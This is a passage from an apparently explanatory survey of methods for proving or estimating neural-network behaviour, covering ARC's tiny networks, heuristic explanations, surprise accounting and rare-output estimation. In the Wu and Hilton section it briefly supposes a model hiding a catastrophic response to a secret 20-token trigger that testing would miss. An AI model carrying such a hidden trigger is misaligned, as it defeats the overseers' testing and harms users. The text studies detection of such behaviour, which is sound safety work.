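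*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes another use for compact proofs, grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, and cites later work by Wu et al. and Jaburi et al. that uses the method. A better explanation should give a tighter limit for a proof of the same length. Interpretability researchers can use this grade even when the limit is much too loose to support a safety claim.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

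The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks, indicates how far full understanding extends. In one family, each network takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

The smallest reads two numbers, has ten weights and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Its researchers worked out this rate from the weights. The network should change its answer exactly where the two numbers are equal, which is a diagonal line through the origin. Near that line, the output depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2^11. The actual boundary therefore misses the diagonal by an angle of about 2^-12 radians on each side of the origin. The inputs are Gaussian and equally likely to lie in any direction, so the failure rate is

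(2 × 2^-12) / 2π ≈ 1 / 13,000.

Estimating the failure rate equally well by testing would take tens of thousands of runs. Someone who understands this network can work out its failure rate, identify the inputs on which it fails, and choose weights with which it would never fail.

The next network takes three numbers as input and has 32 weights. The researchers believe they more or less understand it, and their best estimates of its accuracy were about as efficient as sampling. They then put substantial effort into a network that takes ten numbers, has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. They could explain five of its 16 neurons, one of which tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the others have too many strong connections to separate into simple parts. The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy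 from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

The transformers that find the largest of four numbers are bigger, but their task has a much simpler solution, and a loose proof requires only a partial understanding of how they work. Neither result is encouraging for proofs about a model with a trillion parameters.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has concluded that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Hilton argues for this in its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with why the network works. Proving that there is no hidden pattern is often extremely hard. Hilton gives the example of the digits of π. About a tenth of them seem to be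 zeros, as one would expect of random digits, but mathematicians had not been able to prove that this holds in the long run.

The centre's alternative is to assume that there is no pattern unless someone points one out, and to calculate a best guess. It calls the reasoning behind such a guess a heuristic explanation. An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* amounts to estimating the sum of twenty decimal digits. An unknown digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9. If the first two turn out to be 5 and 4, the estimate is

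5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90.

From the same information, a proof can establish only that the sum is between 9 and 171. The estimate is far more useful than this range if the other digits are unrelated, but it is badly wrong if they are all nines.

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applies this approach to a transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. The calculation roughly follows the second proof in the table, but approximates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to Hilton, the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits.

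An estimator also needs some way to tell whether it has missed a pattern. Hilton proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks after the explanation. His example is a logical circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last step is an "or" raises the expected share of "true" outputs to three quarters. That costs one bit for the observation and leaves

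256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits.

The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. The partial explanation gives an estimated failure rate of 25% for a circuit that never fails, and the large remaining surprise is a sign that this explanation is incomplete.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

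Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways of estimating the probability that a particular token is a model's most likely next token. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. They chose tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

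To estimate the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that sample, so the estimates are rough for events that rare.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which here means changing the distribution of inputs and reweighting the results. If a word that normally appears once in a thousand inputs now appears in half of them, each event found with that word counts for 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. The simpler method separately raises the probability of each token that makes the event more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that produce the event only in combination.

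The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, records the last layer's activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method counts how many of them would produce the rare token, without having to find an input that does.

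Importance sampling performed best, with the version that changes tokens separately ahead on the smaller models and the random-walk version ahead on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came third, and a simple Gaussian extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

Wu and Hilton still prefer the internal methods in the long run, because importance sampling works only if it can find failures. They give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the bits as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 2^-256. Similarly, if a model responds catastrophically to one secret string of 20 tokens, a search would almost certainly miss the string, but analysing the weights might reveal the part of the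 network that detects it.

To help with inputs that nobody anticipated, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give every input the model could receive in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The estimator would have to handle probabilities far below one in a billion, and the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model's output on random text couldn't meet it by accident.

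In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued these experiments in the same setting. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided this, but its estimates tended to be too high because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

Their own method splits one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with internal activity patterns, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, makes variations of them and repeats. If half the patterns pass each of thirty rounds, the estimate is 2^-30, or about one in a billion. The variations come from a statistical model fitted to the network's ordinary activity, so the estimate is biased if that model is wrong in the tails.

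The best method depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When Parulekar and Liu scored overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A regulator would probably also penalise underestimates heavily. But quadratic logit decomposition can still underestimate, whereas a proven upper limit can never be too low.

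All these experiments concern a single output token, which a developer could simply block. The harmful behaviour people worry about usually takes many tokens or actions.

### Estimates from the weights alone

The centre's latest results are for untrained networks. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied ordinary layered networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Without running the network, their program works through the layers in order, as bound propagation does, but it passes on a description of how the neurons' values are distributed instead of limits on them. The description starts with averages and correlations, and more detailed versions add quantities called cumulants that measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian.

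The method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. In networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, the method estimated the chance that a neuron in the last hidden layer exceeds a threshold. With as much computation as 5,695 random tests would take, its error was under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, whereas the random tests would nearly always find no such event. The method still outperformed the alternatives at probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

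This approach suits wide random networks because each neuron adds up many unrelated values, and such sums are close to Gaussian. The two-ReLU network shows how the estimate can fail when a sum is not close to Gaussian. With independent standard Gaussian inputs x₁ and x₂, its output z has a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 1.17. An estimator that assumed z was Gaussian with these values would put the chance that z exceeds 6 at about 0.0015%. But when both ReLUs are on, z = 2x₁, so z exceeds 6 whenever x₁ exceeds 3. The true chance is about 0.14%, some ninety times the estimate. Tracking more cumulants would reduce this error, but someone has to know which ones matter.

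Training makes this harder because it can create the kind of pattern that the estimator leaves out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after every step of training to include each new pattern as it forms. The centre has not yet worked out how to do this. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

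If the estimates worked for trained networks, developers could use them during training to reduce the probability of a dangerous event that never appears in the training data, much as certified training reduces the worst case that a verifier can't exclude. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising an estimated error, without showing it any examples. It learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

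### When the assumptions are wrong

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example that shows both the appeal of estimates and their weakness. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18,

and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. Measuring it directly would take about 10^18.

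But if the same unusual inputs trigger all three conditions, the probability is 10^-6, a trillion times higher. A proof that uses only the three separate rates has to allow for this, so it can't establish a bound below 10^-6. The 10^-18 figure depends on the claim that the conditions are independent. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

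An explanation could include evidence that the conditions are independent. For large networks, however, the centre expects explanations to be as big as the network and just as hard for people to read. It also doesn't require the estimator to check that an explanation is true, arguing that this is acceptable if the method that produces explanations is accurate on average over the randomness of training. This gives much weaker assurance about a particular network than a checked proof does. The average can be excellent even if the method fails badly on a few training runs, and the network being deployed may come from one of them.

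In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, the centre's director, points out that nobody can use a large language model's mechanism to predict how often it will solve simple random maths problems, although anyone can measure this. He thinks good explanations very probably exist, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the network. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

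### Proofs written by AI

AI may change how much work these proofs take. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing formal proofs because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

He expects this to make formal verification much less work, so that engineers can verify far more software. Without such help, experts spent about 20 person-years verifying one operating system kernel, seL4.

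Ordinary software is easier to verify than a neural network, partly because its properties are easier to state. The programmer also usually had a reason for thinking the code would satisfy those properties, and a proof can follow that reasoning. Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers are good, without recording why they are good.

A faster search for proofs also doesn't shorten the shortest proof. Because verification is NP-complete, some true properties of networks probably have no short proof for an AI to find. Where a short proof exists, AI could help a great deal. Gross and colleagues designed 102 proof strategies for one simple task, and a single refinement doubled the accuracy they could prove. An AI system could try many thousands of strategies and adapt them to each network. It might also find patterns that people have missed in the leftover errors.

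AI has already contributed to proofs about trained networks in less direct ways, through the verifier Vibecheck and Murray's theorems about rounding. In both cases the AI contributed something general, which an ordinary calculation then applied to each network. For a language model, someone would still have to define a harmful answer before an AI prover had a statement to prove.
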